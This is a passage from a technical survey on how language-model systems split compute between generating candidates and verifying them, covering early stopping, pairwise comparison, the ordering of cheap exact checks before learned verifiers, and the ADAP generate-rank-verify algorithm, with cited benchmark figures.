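Part of the budget can also go to candidates from a second generator, but different models often fail on the same problems. Llama-3-8B's and Gemma-7B's success rates on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two would have added 5 points. SPLIT predicted a gain of 2.4 points, and the actual gain was 1.6.

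### Stopping at the first acceptance

A system that picks at random from the accepted candidates gains nothing by generating more after the first acceptance, because every accepted candidate has the same probability of being correct, a/s. The system can therefore generate candidates one at a time until one passes, then release it.

On average, this takes (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)/s candidates. In the example with 10% false accepts and a limit of 16, that is 3.8 candidates, and success stays at 69%. The savings were much smaller in Iyengar's simulation on CodeContests, from 5% of the compute at the smallest budget to 25% at the largest. Most of those problems were too hard for any of the generators and the tests rarely accepted a wrong program, so the system usually ran to its limit. When it used the saved compute on unsolved problems and also switched generators as results came in, success rose by 0.56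 points on average, matching the best fixed plan in hindsight.

Generating candidates one at a time makes the user wait longer than generating them in parallel. A compromise is to generate a small batch first and continue only if the verifier rejects all of it. Garg, Tekin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to read two solutions, explain what is wrong with them and rate each from 0 to 10 (*Calibrated Reasoning*, 2025). Their system starts with two candidates and generates more only if the verifier judges both wrong. With the larger Qwen3-32B as generator, it reached 77% accuracy on AIME 2025 using three quarters of the tokens that majority voting used. It was more accurate than voting when the limit on the number of candidates was low, and about as accurate when the limit was higher.

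This kind of retrying only works if the verifier can detect when both answers are wrong. Before training, Garg and colleagues' model gave high ratings to almost everything, so a system that relied on it would nearly always have stopped after the first two candidates. Majority voting also fails to detect wrong answers when they agree.

### Sharing a budget between tasks

An operator with many tasks and one budget must also decide which tasks get more attempts. A common rule gives the hardest tasks the most attempts. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, tested this rule on stored solutions to mathematics, programming and formal proof problems.

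If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, one more attempt after the first k changes the outcome with probability p(1 − p)ᵏ, because the first k must fail and the next must succeed. For k = 3, this probability peaks at about 11% when p = 0.25. It falls to about 2% for a task that the generator solves one time in fifty, and to 0.1% for one it solves nine times in ten. Extra attempts therefore help most on tasks of middling difficulty. When the operator had to fix the number of attempts in advance, the best rule that favoured hard tasks achieved at most 13% of the possible gain on workloads that the models mostly failed, and half or more on workloads that they mostly solved.

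If a verifier can confirm each success, the operator can stop working on solved tasks and attempt the remaining ones in turn. Bae found that no policy did better than this without information about which tasks were solvable. The most useful information was a related model's record on the same tasks. On the hardest workload, using this record raised the share of solved problems from 14% to 27% at an average of 16 attempts per problem. Such records exist for tasks in training sets and regression tests, which models attempt repeatedly, but not for new questions from users.

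False accepts quickly removed this gain. A false-accept rate of 2% cut it by about 40% and a rate of 5% almost erased it, whereas wrongly rejecting 20% of correct answers made little difference. False accepts do more damage partly because they end work on the task, while a rejected correct answer can come up again. The precision ceiling also helps to explain the difference: if the generator is right 2% of the time and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, the ceiling is 29%, even if the verifier accepts every correct answer.

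### More candidates or more verdicts

A generative verifier can write several verdicts on the same candidate, and the system can average them. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this with majority voting at equal compute. They used the same model, or a fine-tuned version of it, as generator and verifier, and measured the cost as

cost = S × (1 + λV)

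where S is the number of solutions, V the number of verdicts on each, and λ the length of a verdict relative to a solution. With verdicts twice as long as solutions and 32 verdicts on each, one solution costs as much as 65 solutions without a verifier.

Voting was better for most practical budgets. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, verification needed eight times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Verification helped more on harder problems. On AIME 2024, it was nearly twice as accurate as voting but used 256 times the compute. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, verification needed four times the compute to match voting on AIME 2025.

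For compute budgets large enough to make verification worthwhile, Singhi and colleagues estimated that the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, where C is the budget, and the best number of verdicts per solution in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split would therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each. They summarise this as scaling solutions 1.5 to 2 times faster than verdicts, a comparison of the exponents. The figures come from Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, and other models showed the same tendency.

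Iyengar tested an adapted version of the rule that starts with one verdict per candidate and always uses the best generator from the pilot. On MATH-500, it came within 0.05 points of the best plan and did slightly better than SPLIT, but it lost 1.2 points on GPQA. On MATH it lost 12 points, for the same reason as the strongest-model rule: it chose a generator that did not fit within small budgets. The original rule did not cover the choice of generator, so the GPQA result is a fairer test of that rule. Developers can use the exponents as a starting point for a generative verifier on mathematics, but they should measure the split again for other tasks.

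The rule matters much less for a small verifier that only outputs a score, like the one from Montgomery and colleagues, because it adds almost no compute per candidate. The comparison with voting applies mainly to tasks with short final answers, not to code.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

Whether the verifier scores candidates separately or compares them with each other can matter as much as the number of calls it makes. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem with 16 candidate programs, four of them correct. When a model rated each program separately, it gave 12 of the 16 full marks, and the system released one that passed the examples but was too slow for large inputs. When the same model compared the programs two at a time, the system chose a correct one that used a faster method.

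Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs, which would take too many calls to compare. Singh and colleagues first include every candidate in at least two comparisons. In each, the model rates both programs from 1 to 10, and a wide win counts for more than a narrow one. The system then ranks the candidates and uses the remaining calls to compare neighbours in the ranking, where the order is least certain. On one programming benchmark, this reached 76.3% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

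A budget of 64 model calls allows 32 candidates with one rating each, or 16 candidates and 48 pairwise comparisons. At this budget, Qwen3-4B averaged about 33% on programming benchmarks with separate ratings and about 45% with comparisons. Each comparison uses more compute than a rating because its input includes two programs, so the advantage at equal compute is probably smaller. In software repair, using comparisons to choose among eight patches from Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 33.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 28.3% for separate ratings and 26.3% for always taking the first patch.

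### When to skip verification

With enough candidates, picking from the accepted ones beats a single attempt only if the verifier's precision is higher than the generator's success rate. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call this difference *verifier gain* in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. It equals a/s − p in the formula, and it is positive whenever the verifier accepts correct candidates more often than wrong ones. A small gain may not justify the cost of verifying.

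Lu and colleagues measured the gain for 37 models on nine sets of tasks. It was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when the verifier was another model from the same family, and usually largest when the verifier came from a different family. Models were more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

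Singh and colleagues nevertheless got large improvements from models that judged their own programs, probably because the models compared programs in pairs, whereas Lu and colleagues asked for a yes or no on one answer at a time. A model that is too lenient towards its own work might accept both programs in a pair and still recognise which is better. A developer with only one model should therefore try comparisons before giving up on verification, but should not expect much from the model's yes-or-no verdicts on its own answers.

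The gains also depend on the task. Lu and colleagues found higher gains for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for questions that depend on factual knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving it, but a model that lacks the relevant fact can't easily check an answer that depends on it.

Verification is also a poor use of the budget when majority voting is already close to its limit. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) studied multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times, and a second model watched the video again and chose among the answers. On the VRBench benchmark, voting was right 91% of the time, and both of the strong verifiers tested there lowered accuracy, by 3.3 and 1.6 points. On TempCompass, voting scored 79%, and the verifier Muse Spark 1.1 raised this to 87%. When stronger candidates lifted the vote to 87.5%,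 the same verifier no longer helped. No verifier improved on a vote above roughly 87%, but this threshold is based on only two sets of answers and may differ for other tasks.

Sometimes the verifier should answer the question itself. Muse Spark improved the TempCompass score by 8 points when it selected from eight candidate answers, but it scored another 1.1 points higher when it answered without seeing them, so generating the candidates was unnecessary. Candidates did help the much weaker Phi-3.5-Vision on Video-Holmes, a harder benchmark. It scored 19 points higher with them than without them, but still finished 7 points below the vote.

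A developer can find both problems in advance with a small set of labelled questions. Once the candidates exist, the developer can measure the vote's accuracy without any further runs, and can measure how well the verifier does alone with one more run. If choosing among candidates beats neither, *Selecting or Solving?* recommends using whichever of the two scored higher.

### Measuring the verifier again when the generator changes

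A verifier's error rates also depend on the generator. Across 17 generators, the false-accept rate of HumanEval's original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar found that more accurate generators tended to have higher false-accept rates, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.95 for ten generators on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks.

A plan based on old measurements can therefore be badly wrong. A developer might measure the tests with the weakest generator and then switch to the strongest. For tasks that the new generator solves one time in five, the old false-accept rate of 1.5% would limit precision to 94%, even if the tests accept every correct program. The new rate of 31% limits it to 45%. The stronger generator may still solve more tasks overall, but generating extra candidates for its hard tasks will help much less than the plan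 assumed.

Language models acting as verifiers show the same pattern. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as judges of one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. In the examples the researchers examined, weak models contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

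Verification therefore added most to weak and medium generators. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. A developer who already has a good verifier might save money by using a smaller generator. Zhou and colleagues found that when the generator was strong, GPT-4o offered little advantage over a verifier with 7 billion parameters.

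For reward models, setting a separate threshold for each generator can remove the effect. Iyengar compared two generators on MATH-500 using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B passed more often than those from Llama-3.1-8B with 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar set each generator's threshold so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened with only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce.

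Raising the threshold works because it offsets the higher scores that the reward models gave to all of the larger generator's answers, right or wrong. A test suite only passes or fails a program, so it has no threshold to raise, and reducing its false accepts requires better tests. Adjusting a reward model's threshold is easier, but it still requires a labelled sample from the new generator, because the developer has to know which answers are correct to find the threshold that 90% of them pass.

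## Cheap exact checks before a learned verifier

In *staged verification*, the system first runs checks that never reject a correct candidate, discards every candidate that fails one, and has a learned verifier rank the rest. This is a simple *cascade*, a sequence in which one check's verdict decides whether the next one runs. For a programming task, the system might discard the programs that don't compile or that fail a quick test, then have a reward model choose among the others.

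A candidate discarded by an exact check uses no further compute, and the learned verifier can't mistakenly score it highest. If the checks reject only wrong candidates, filtering can't make the final choice worse.

### Which check to run first

Suppose a candidate has to pass two checks. Check 1 costs c₁ per candidate and passes a share p₁ of them, and check 2 costs c₂ and passes a share p₂. If the checks are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the other, the average cost per candidate is:

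- c₁ + p₁c₂ with check 1 first
- c₂ + p₂c₁ with check 2 first

Check 1 should go first if c₁ + p₁c₂ < c₂ + p₂c₁. Rearranging gives c₁(1 − p₂) < c₂(1 − p₁), or

c₁/(1 − p₁) < c₂/(1 − p₂)

If a check costs c per candidate and passes a share p of candidates, its average cost per rejection is c/(1 − p). For any number of independent checks, the total cost is lowest when they run from the lowest value of c/(1 − p) to the highest. If two neighbouring checks are in the wrong order, swapping them lowers their combined cost without changing the cost of the others, because the same share of candidates passes both in either order.

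A verifier that only ranks candidates rejects none, so it goes last. However, a learned score that takes little compute can also filter candidates before an exact check that takes much more. A filter saves compute if c/(1 − p) is less than the compute all later steps would use on one candidate, where c is the compute the filter uses per candidate and p is the fraction of candidates it passes.

Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) timed checks of this kind in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, using programs that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for CodeContests. The programs were in Python, which needs no separate compilation step, so a syntax check replaces the compiler. The shares rejected are percentages of tokens, which should be close to the percentages of programs.

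| Check | Time per program | Share rejected | Time per rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | 0.16 ms | 0.76% | 21 ms |
| One test | 7.6 ms | 88.9% | 8.5 ms |
| Reward model (1.5 billion parameters) | 44.4 ms | none, it only ranks | – |

The test should run first. It takes more than 40 times as long as the syntax check, but it rejects so many more programs that it takes less time per rejection. With the test in front of the reward model, the average program should take 7.6 + 0.111 × 44.4 = 12.5 milliseconds, compared with 44.4 for the reward model alone. The measured time was 17 milliseconds, perhaps because the machine with the graphics processor had fewer CPU cores for running tests.

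Putting the syntax check before the test would add 0.16 milliseconds per program and save at most 0.06. For a 14-billion-parameter generator, however, running the syntax check first is faster. It rejected 4.9% of that model's output, so it takes only 3.2 milliseconds per rejection, compared with 8.8 for the test. In either case, the syntax check changes the total time by a fraction of a millisecond, so an operator could leave it out with little effect.

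### The same problem in databases

Database researchers worked out this rule for queries with slow conditions. In *Predicate Migration*, Hellerstein and Stonebraker (1993) observed that database systems assumed every condition took no time to check and applied them in an arbitrary order. One of their queries looked for satellite maps from a certain week and channel that showed more than 1% snow cover. The week and channel were simple look-ups, but measuring snow cover required analysing the picture. Checking the week and channel first cut the running time from over 20 minutes to about 3 seconds. Hellerstein and Stonebraker sort conditions by (p − 1)/c, from lowest to highest, which gives the same order as c/(1 − p). They credit the result to W. E. Smith's 1956 work on job scheduling.

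Some checks have to run in a fixed order. A C program has to compile before a test can run it, even if the test has the lower cost per rejection. For such cases, Hellerstein and Stonebraker used a result by Monma and Sidney that the two checks should run back to back. The pair is then ordered among the other checks as a single check that costs c₁ + p₁c₂ and passes a share p₁p₂ of its inputs.

The problem has become important again because a database condition can now be a call to a language model, for example to find reviews that complain about delivery. *iPDB* (2026) postpones these calls so that ordinary conditions can remove rows first. Ordering several such calls requires an estimate of how many rows each one passes. According to *Larch* (2026), two earlier systems get this estimate by running every model-based condition on a random 5% of the documents before the query starts. Larch instead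 learns from the calls the query makes anyway. *Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (2026) reports that each update takes about 7 milliseconds and runs in the background during the next call, which takes hundreds of milliseconds. It also extends the ordering rule to combinations of "and" and "or". A verification stage could estimate its pass rates from live traffic in the same way.

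### Checks that catch the same errors

The rule assumes that checks reject candidates independently, but real checks often reject the same ones. For example, a syntax check placed after a test rejects nothing, because any program with a syntax error has already failed the test. Tests also overlap. On CodeContests, one test removed 89% of the 7-billion-parameter model's output. A second, independent test with the same pass rate would have left about 1%, but ten actual tests left nearly 7%.

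Ignoring this overlap can lead a system to run many unnecessary checks. In *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (2004), Babu, Motwani and colleagues give an example in which the numbers 1 to 100 arrive equally often and pass through n filters. One filter accepts only 50 to 100, and the rest are identical and accept only 1 to 49. Each identical filter rejects 51% of the numbers and the different one rejects 49%, so a system that assumes independence runs all the identical filters first. With ten filters, it runs an average of 5.4 per number. Running one identical filter and then the different one would reject every number after an average of 1.49.

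Finding the best order for dependent checks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Babu and colleagues use an approximation. It picks the check with the lowest cost per rejection, remeasures the remaining checks on only the candidates that passed, and repeats until every check has a place. This order never costs more than four times as much as the best one, and in their experiments it usually was the best one. A stage with three or four checks has at most 24 orders, so its operator can compare them all.

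The measurements require data that a cascade doesn't normally produce, because a candidate that fails one check never reaches the later ones. Babu and colleagues get this data by running the remaining filters on a random sample of rejected items.

### Ten tests and a reward model

Orlanski and colleagues then measured how filters affect both speed and accuracy. They used problems from CodeContests, HumanEval, MBPP and GSM8K, with the GSM8K answers written as short programs. Qwen 2.5 Coder models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters wrote 128 programs for each problem. The learned verifiers were two outcome reward models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from CodeContests and GSM8K.

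Before running these, the researchers applied a syntax check, a lint check (which looks for likely errors without running the program) or the first few tests from each problem's suite. They used the full suite to determine which programs were correct. They also tried replacing the reward model with majority voting, which here means choosing the program text that occurs most often.

Accuracy is Best-of-64, the probability that the top-ranked of 64 randomly chosen programs is correct. Speed is the number of programs that the whole procedure checks per second. The methods with a reward model used one graphics processor, and the others used a machine with many CPU cores that cost roughly the same to rent. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter generator and the larger reward model:

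| Method | CodeContests accuracy | Programs per second | HumanEval accuracy | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting alone | 2.55% | 64,778 | 84.21% | 48,078 |
| Reward model alone | 6.34% | 22.53 | 81.37% | 64.14 |
| Syntax check + reward model | 6.58% | 25.09 | 82.37% | 66.88 |
| Lint check + reward model | 6.60% | 22.64 | 82.23% | 55.19 |
| One test + reward model | 16.86% | 58.35 | 85.98% | 63.32 |
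| Ten tests + voting | 17.12% | 120.93 | 92.46% | 650.77 |
| Ten tests + reward model | 18.06% | 65.80 | 90.05% | 72.83 |
| Full test suite | 20.69% | 2.95 | 95.97% | 22.19 |

The full test suite finds a correct program whenever there is one, so its accuracy equals coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the 64 programs is correct. On CodeContests, ten tests followed by the reward model reached 87% of that accuracy and were 22 times as fast as the full suite. At cloud prices from January 2026, checking 100,000 programs cost $28 with the full suite and between $1.30 and $2.40 with tests followed by a reward model.

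Most of the improvement came from the tests. On CodeContests, filtering programs with ten tests and then voting scored less than a point below filtering with ten tests and then using the reward model, and was almost twice as fast. The vote itself contributed little. For a typical problem, 127 of the 128 programs had different texts, so choosing the most common one was close to picking a survivor at random. On HumanEval, voting beat the reward model by 2.4 points, probably because the same short program often came up several times. The reward model was more useful on CodeContests with the 14-billion-parameter generator, where it raised accuracy from 25.83% to 28.10%.

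Averaged over the four sets of problems, syntax checks removed only 1.3% of the 14-billion-parameter model's output, and lint checks removed 2.6%. The lint check saved no time because it was too slow for the few programs it caught. On CodeContests, it took about 62 milliseconds per rejection, while the reward model took 44 to score a program. Tests can also fail to save time when most programs pass them. On HumanEval, one test removed only 8% of the output and left the speed almost unchanged, though it still raised the reward model's accuracy by 4.6 points.

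Alternatively, Orlanski and colleagues suggest running a few tests on every program and then the full suite on those that pass, though they did not test this design. If the programs that pass took as long to check as the average program, running ten tests and then the full suite would check about 33 programs per second on CodeContests, 11 times as many as the full suite alone, with almost no loss of accuracy. They might take longer because few crash early, or less time because the filter has removed programs that never finish.

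These results are close to a best case for filtering. The filter's tests came from the suite that defined correctness, so a program that failed one was wrong unless it had only exceeded the filter's 3-second limit and would have finished within the full suite's 30 seconds. The problems were also small enough for tests to start quickly. Orlanski and colleagues expect reward models to be more useful where preparing the test environment takes a lot of time or compute.

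### Why filtering raised accuracy

The researchers did not retrain the reward model after filtering, so accuracy could rise only if the filter removed wrong programs that the model had ranked above correct ones. The model ranked 128 programs per problem, with rank 1 as the best. Programs that failed the syntax check had an average rank of 113, and the best-ranked one for each problem averaged 107, so the model would rarely have chosen them anyway. Programs that failed one of the ten tests had an average rank of 83, but the best-ranked one for each problem averaged 35. The best rank matters more than the average because a system that generates many candidates releases only the one ranked first.

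Many of the highly ranked failures looked almost identical to correct code. In Python, `/` gives an exact quotient while `//` rounds down to a whole number, and confusing the two can break a program. This mistake appeared in 2.9% of the CodeContests programs and in 3.4% of those in the reward model's top 16, so the model did not rank programs lower for it. A related mistake is to write `int(x / y)` instead of `x // y`. The two agree on positive numbers, but for −3 divided by 2, `int(x / y)` gives −1 and `x // y` gives −2. A test with a suitable negative number reveals the difference.

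The choice of tests hardly mattered. When Orlanski and colleagues drew different random sets of ten tests for the same problem, the false positive rate typically varied by 4 to 5 percentage points. They attribute this to the generators' errors, which tended to make a wrong program fail on most inputs. Stronger generators probably make subtler mistakes, and the HumanEval figures showed that their wrong programs pass tests more often. A filter for a current model may therefore need carefully chosen tests.

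*Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) advises against showing test results to the learned verifier as an alternative to filtering. A model that sees the results bases its judgement on them and so adds less information of its own. The paper's method, which ranks circuit designs written in the hardware language Verilog, collects the test results and the model's judgement separately and combines them only for the final ranking.

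### Rule-based gates in step-by-step search

Filters can also act on unfinished answers in a step-by-step search. Qu (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, adds two exact checks, called gates, before the verifier. The generator has to write each step as an operation with its arguments. The first gate rejects a step that doesn't parse, uses an undefined symbol or applies an operation to the wrong kind of expression. The second rejects a step that contradicts a recorded fact, such as one that concludes x = −3 after the solution has established that x is positive.

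Qu tested this on 500 MATH problems, with Llama 3.2 1B as generator and a process reward model as verifier:

| Method | Verifier calls per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verify every step | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| Gates, then verify all survivors | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| Gates and a learned ranking | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Gates, ranking and a variable number of calls | 44.8 | 55.2% |

The gates alone cut the number of calls by 9% and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, presumably because the reward model had been accepting some of the invalid steps. Most of the improvement came from the two later additions, which use a learned score to decide which steps to verify and how many. Beam search with 64 calls reached 51.8%. Qu describes the gates as precise but incomplete, since they reject only steps that break an explicit rule, and a step that passes may still be wrong.

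A fixed rule can also determine when to call the verifier. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a preliminary study of a coding agent using MiniMax-M2.7. The agent solved 76.0% of the tasks when every step was verified, which multiplied the total cost by 2.32. It solved 76.6% when only the closeout steps were verified, the 4% of steps in which it wraps up its work, and this multiplied the cost by 1.29. Verifying at regular intervals did not work as well, so the saving depended on which steps were verified as well as how many.

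### When a filter rejects correct answers

An exact check applies its rules consistently, but the rules may not match the task. A filter that looks for a boxed final answer rejects a solution that gives the answer in its last sentence instead. In Qu's search, a valid step would fail the first gate if the generator wrote it as ordinary prose. Neither would reach the learned verifier, which might have accepted both as correct.

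The damage from wrongful rejections depends on whether they are spread evenly across tasks. Suppose each of 16 candidates is correct with probability 0.2, so that at least one is correct on 97% of tasks. If a filter rejects each correct candidate independently with probability 0.2, at least one correct candidate survives on 1 − (1 − 0.16)¹⁶ = 94% of tasks. If it instead rejects every correct candidate on a fifth of the tasks, that figure falls to 78%, and generating more candidates barely helps. Errors of form tend to be of the second kind, because a generator often writes all its answers to a task in the same style. Most of the wrongful rejections that Yin and colleagues examined were also of this kind.

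The lint check in Orlanski and colleagues' experiment probably discarded some correct programs. A lint tool warns about code that looks faulty, and some of that code works. With the 14-billion-parameter generator on CodeContests, the check lowered the larger reward model's accuracy from 12.86% to 8.90% and the smaller one's from 10.99% to 7.89%. Removing only wrong programs can't lower the accuracy of a fixed ranking, so the check must have removed correct ones, unless the runs differed in some other way. The researchers do not discuss this result.

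Model-written tests are another risky filter, because the model can get the expected output wrong. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) asked models to write ten tests for each of 164 HumanEval problems, then used the tests to rank five programs of known quality. Depending on the model, the tests put the best program first in 56% to 88% of cases, while reward models did so in 60% to 77%. Some failures were ties, where the tests were too weak to separate a faulty program from the correct one, and in others the tests wrongly rejected the correct program. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably write better tests.

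Ficek and colleagues ranked programs by the share of tests they passed. One wrong test lowers a correct program's score by a tenth, but the program can still come first. If programs had to pass every test, the same error would eliminate it. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes a training method meant to make the tests themselves more reliable. The method first rewards a model for writing sound tests without copying the examples in the problem, and only then for writing tests that expose wrong programs.

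Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, also avoid vetoes in their system for scoring answers to open-ended requests, such as writing tasks. A language model reads each request and writes checking programs, but only for surface requirements such as length, required words and layout. The system averages the share of checks an answer passes with two scores from a language model. Adding the checks raised accuracy on RewardBench v2, a test of how well a system ranks answers, from 84.7% to 85.1% overall, and from 68.3% to 71.0% on requests with precise instructions. Averaging protects correct answers from a faulty check, but lets an answer that really is too long win on its other merits. A veto is better when a requirement is strict and the check has proved reliable.

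A developer can test a check's reliability by running it on answers already known to be correct, including ones in unusual formats. After release, the sampling method of Babu and colleagues can help. The system sends a small random share of rejected candidates through the remaining checks, and a person reviews those that score well. This shows the operator how often the filter discards good answers and provides the data needed to order the checks. A task on which the filter rejects every candidate also deserves attention. If the filter uses sound tests, all the candidates are wrong, but a format check may be rejecting them because the generator has started to write its answers differently.

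## Cheap learned scores before an expensive check

For many tasks, the reliable check is slow. A full set of hidden tests may run for minutes, and a long formal proof may take longer to check. A system can score every candidate with a small learned verifier and run the slow check only on the most promising ones. The rule of ordering filters by their cost per rejection still applies to a score with a fixed cut-off, but a learned score will also reject some correct candidates.

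If a wrong candidate scores highly, the system wastes a check on it. If a correct candidate scores badly, the system may never check it and may have to generate another. Neither mistake can release a wrong answer if the final check accepts only correct candidates. Tests rarely meet that standard, and a system that keeps checking candidates until one passes has many chances to accept a wrong one. If the tests accept 1% of wrong programs and their errors are independent, a system that checks 60 wrong programs has a 45% chance of accepting at least one.

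### When a candidate is worth checking

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) models a system that looks for one correct answer at the lowest average cost. Generating a candidate and scoring it with a reward model costs c_rew, and running the expensive check costs c_ver. A candidate with score R passes that check with probability h(R). The system can generate and check in any order, and it stops only when a candidate passes.

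Suppose the system knows how common each score is and how often candidates with that score pass. Let J be the average cost of finding a correct answer from scratch. If the system discards a new candidate, it still faces a cost of J. If it checks the candidate, it pays c_ver and faces J again only if the check fails, so the expected cost is c_ver + (1 − h(R))J. Checking is therefore better when h(R) is greater than c_ver/J. This threshold, τ, is the only solution of

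c_ver × E[max(h(R) − τ, 0)] = τ × c_rew

where E is the average over the candidates that the generator produces. The lowest possible average cost is c_ver/τ.

Suppose that 20% of candidates get a high score and pass half the time, while the other 80% get a low score and pass 5% of the time. Generating a candidate costs 1 and checking it costs 10. If τ lies between 5% and 50%, only the high-scoring candidates count in the average, and the equation becomes 10 × 0.2 × (0.5 − τ) = τ. This gives τ = 1/3 and an average cost of 30 per passing candidate, because the system generates ten candidates on average and checks two of them. Checking every candidate would cost 11 per candidate and succeed 14% of the time, for an average of 79 per passing candidate. A low-scoring candidate isn't worth checking because a 5% chance of saving 30 is worth 1.5, which is less than the 10 that the check costs.

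If a check costs only 0.1, τ falls to 1.3%, so even low-scoring candidates are worth checking. Checking every candidate then costs 7.9 on average, compared with 10.2 for checking only the high-scoring ones. The two policies cost the same when a check costs 0.56 times as much as generating a candidate.

Dughmi and colleagues also prove that a system with this knowledge gains nothing by generating a batch first or by keeping low-scoring candidates for later. Their model includes only cost, not the user's waiting time.

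### A search without known pass rates

In practice, the system doesn't know how scores relate to success, and the relationship differs from task to task. Dughmi and colleagues therefore propose ADAP, an algorithm that uses the scores only to rank candidates. It works in rounds:

1. Set a spending level for the round. The level starts at the lower of the two prices and doubles each round.
2. List every combination of a number of candidates and a number of checks whose total cost is at least this level but below the next one. Both numbers must be powers of two, and there can't be more checks than candidates. If no combination fits, go to the next round.
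3. Find the largest number of candidates in any listed combination and generate twice that many. Find the largest number of checks and allow six times that many.
4. Add the new candidates to the unchecked ones from earlier rounds and sort them all by score.
5. Check candidates from the top down, removing each one from the pool. Release the first that passes, or start the next round when the allowance runs out.

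A candidate uses 1 unit and a check uses 10, so one of each uses 11 and nothing fits the levels 1, 2 and 4. The first active round generates 8 candidates and allows 6 checks. The next generates 32 and allows 12, and both numbers double in each round after that. In the example above, the first active round finds a correct answer 67% of the time, and the whole search uses about 58 units on average. This is nearly twice the minimum of 30, but less than the 79 needed to check everything.

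ADAP's average cost is at most about 154 times the minimum, as long as the generator can produce a correct answer and a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. The bound is the product of three factors, 4 × 16 × 2.4. Rounding to powers of two can add the factor of 4, and a round can spend up to 16 times its level. The 2.4 is the total for all rounds, where the round that matches the task counts as 1, the earlier rounds together add at most 1, and the later rounds add about 0.4 on average. The bound is far too large to forecast cost, but the factor is the same for easy and hard tasks, so an easy task can't use up a budget meant for a hard one.

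### When scores mislead

The guarantee requires an assumption about how scores relate to success. Suppose that each candidate has one of 100 equally common scores and that only candidates with one particular score pass. A system given this score in advance can generate candidates until one has it and check only that one, at an average cost of about 110. A system without this information also generates about 100 candidates on average, but it has to try the scores one by one, which takes about 50 checks and brings the total cost to about 600. Dughmi and colleagues prove that, without any such assumption, the worst-case gap between the two systems grows in proportion to c_ver/c_rew.

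They also measured how often their reward models scored a correct candidate above a wrong one for the same problem. For programs, this happened 87% of the time on average, and more often than chance on 96% of the problems. For mathematics, the figures were 60% and 70%, so the assumption seems to fail on many of the mathematics problems. ADAP still finds a correct answer then if one exists, because it keeps generating and checking, but the limit on its computation no longer applies.

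### Savings on mathematics and code

The experiments used 512 stored candidates for each problem. The mathematics problems came from HMMT, a tournament for school students, and the programming problems were medium and hard ones from LiveCodeBench. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the mathematics solutions, and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the programs. The final check compared each mathematics answer with the published one and ran each program on the hidden tests. Dughmi and colleagues kept only problems with at least one correct candidate, which left 27 in mathematics and 83 in programming. They set the prices at 1 and 10.

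Each policy in the table found a correct answer every time. A fixed budget sets how many candidates to generate and how many of the top-scoring ones to check. Its size had to work for ten random orders of the candidates.

| Policy | Average cost, HMMT | Average cost, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest budget for each run, chosen in hindsight | 602 | 180 |
| ADAP | 1,819 | 748 |
| Five budgets, assigned by known difficulty | 2,403 | 1,183 |
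| One fixed budget for all problems | 5,330 | 4,102 |

The single fixed budget cost 2.9 times as much as ADAP on HMMT and 5.5 times as much on LiveCodeBench. A fixed budget equal to ADAP's average cost produced a correct answer in only 74% of the HMMT runs and 88% of the LiveCodeBench runs. ADAP cost three to four times as much as the hindsight budgets. That is far below the theorem's factor of 154, although the theorem uses a different minimum.

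Part of this advantage comes from stopping early. A single budget for all problems has to be large enough for the hardest one, and the comparison counts all of its checks even if the first one passes. Based on the reported figures, that is about 480 checks for every mathematics problem. A fixed policy that stopped at the first success would use fewer checks, and the experiments do not show how much of the gap would remain.

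The price ratio of 10 is also an assumption, and comparing an answer with a published one takes almost no compute. The researchers' estimates imply that generating and scoring a candidate program takes about one second on a graphics processor, and testing it takes 20 to 30 seconds on a CPU core. If a graphics processor rents for 20 to 30 times as much as a core, the two steps cost about the same. When the two steps are priced equally, ADAP was 3.6 times cheaper than the fixed budget on the programming problems and 2.8 times cheaper on the mathematics problems.

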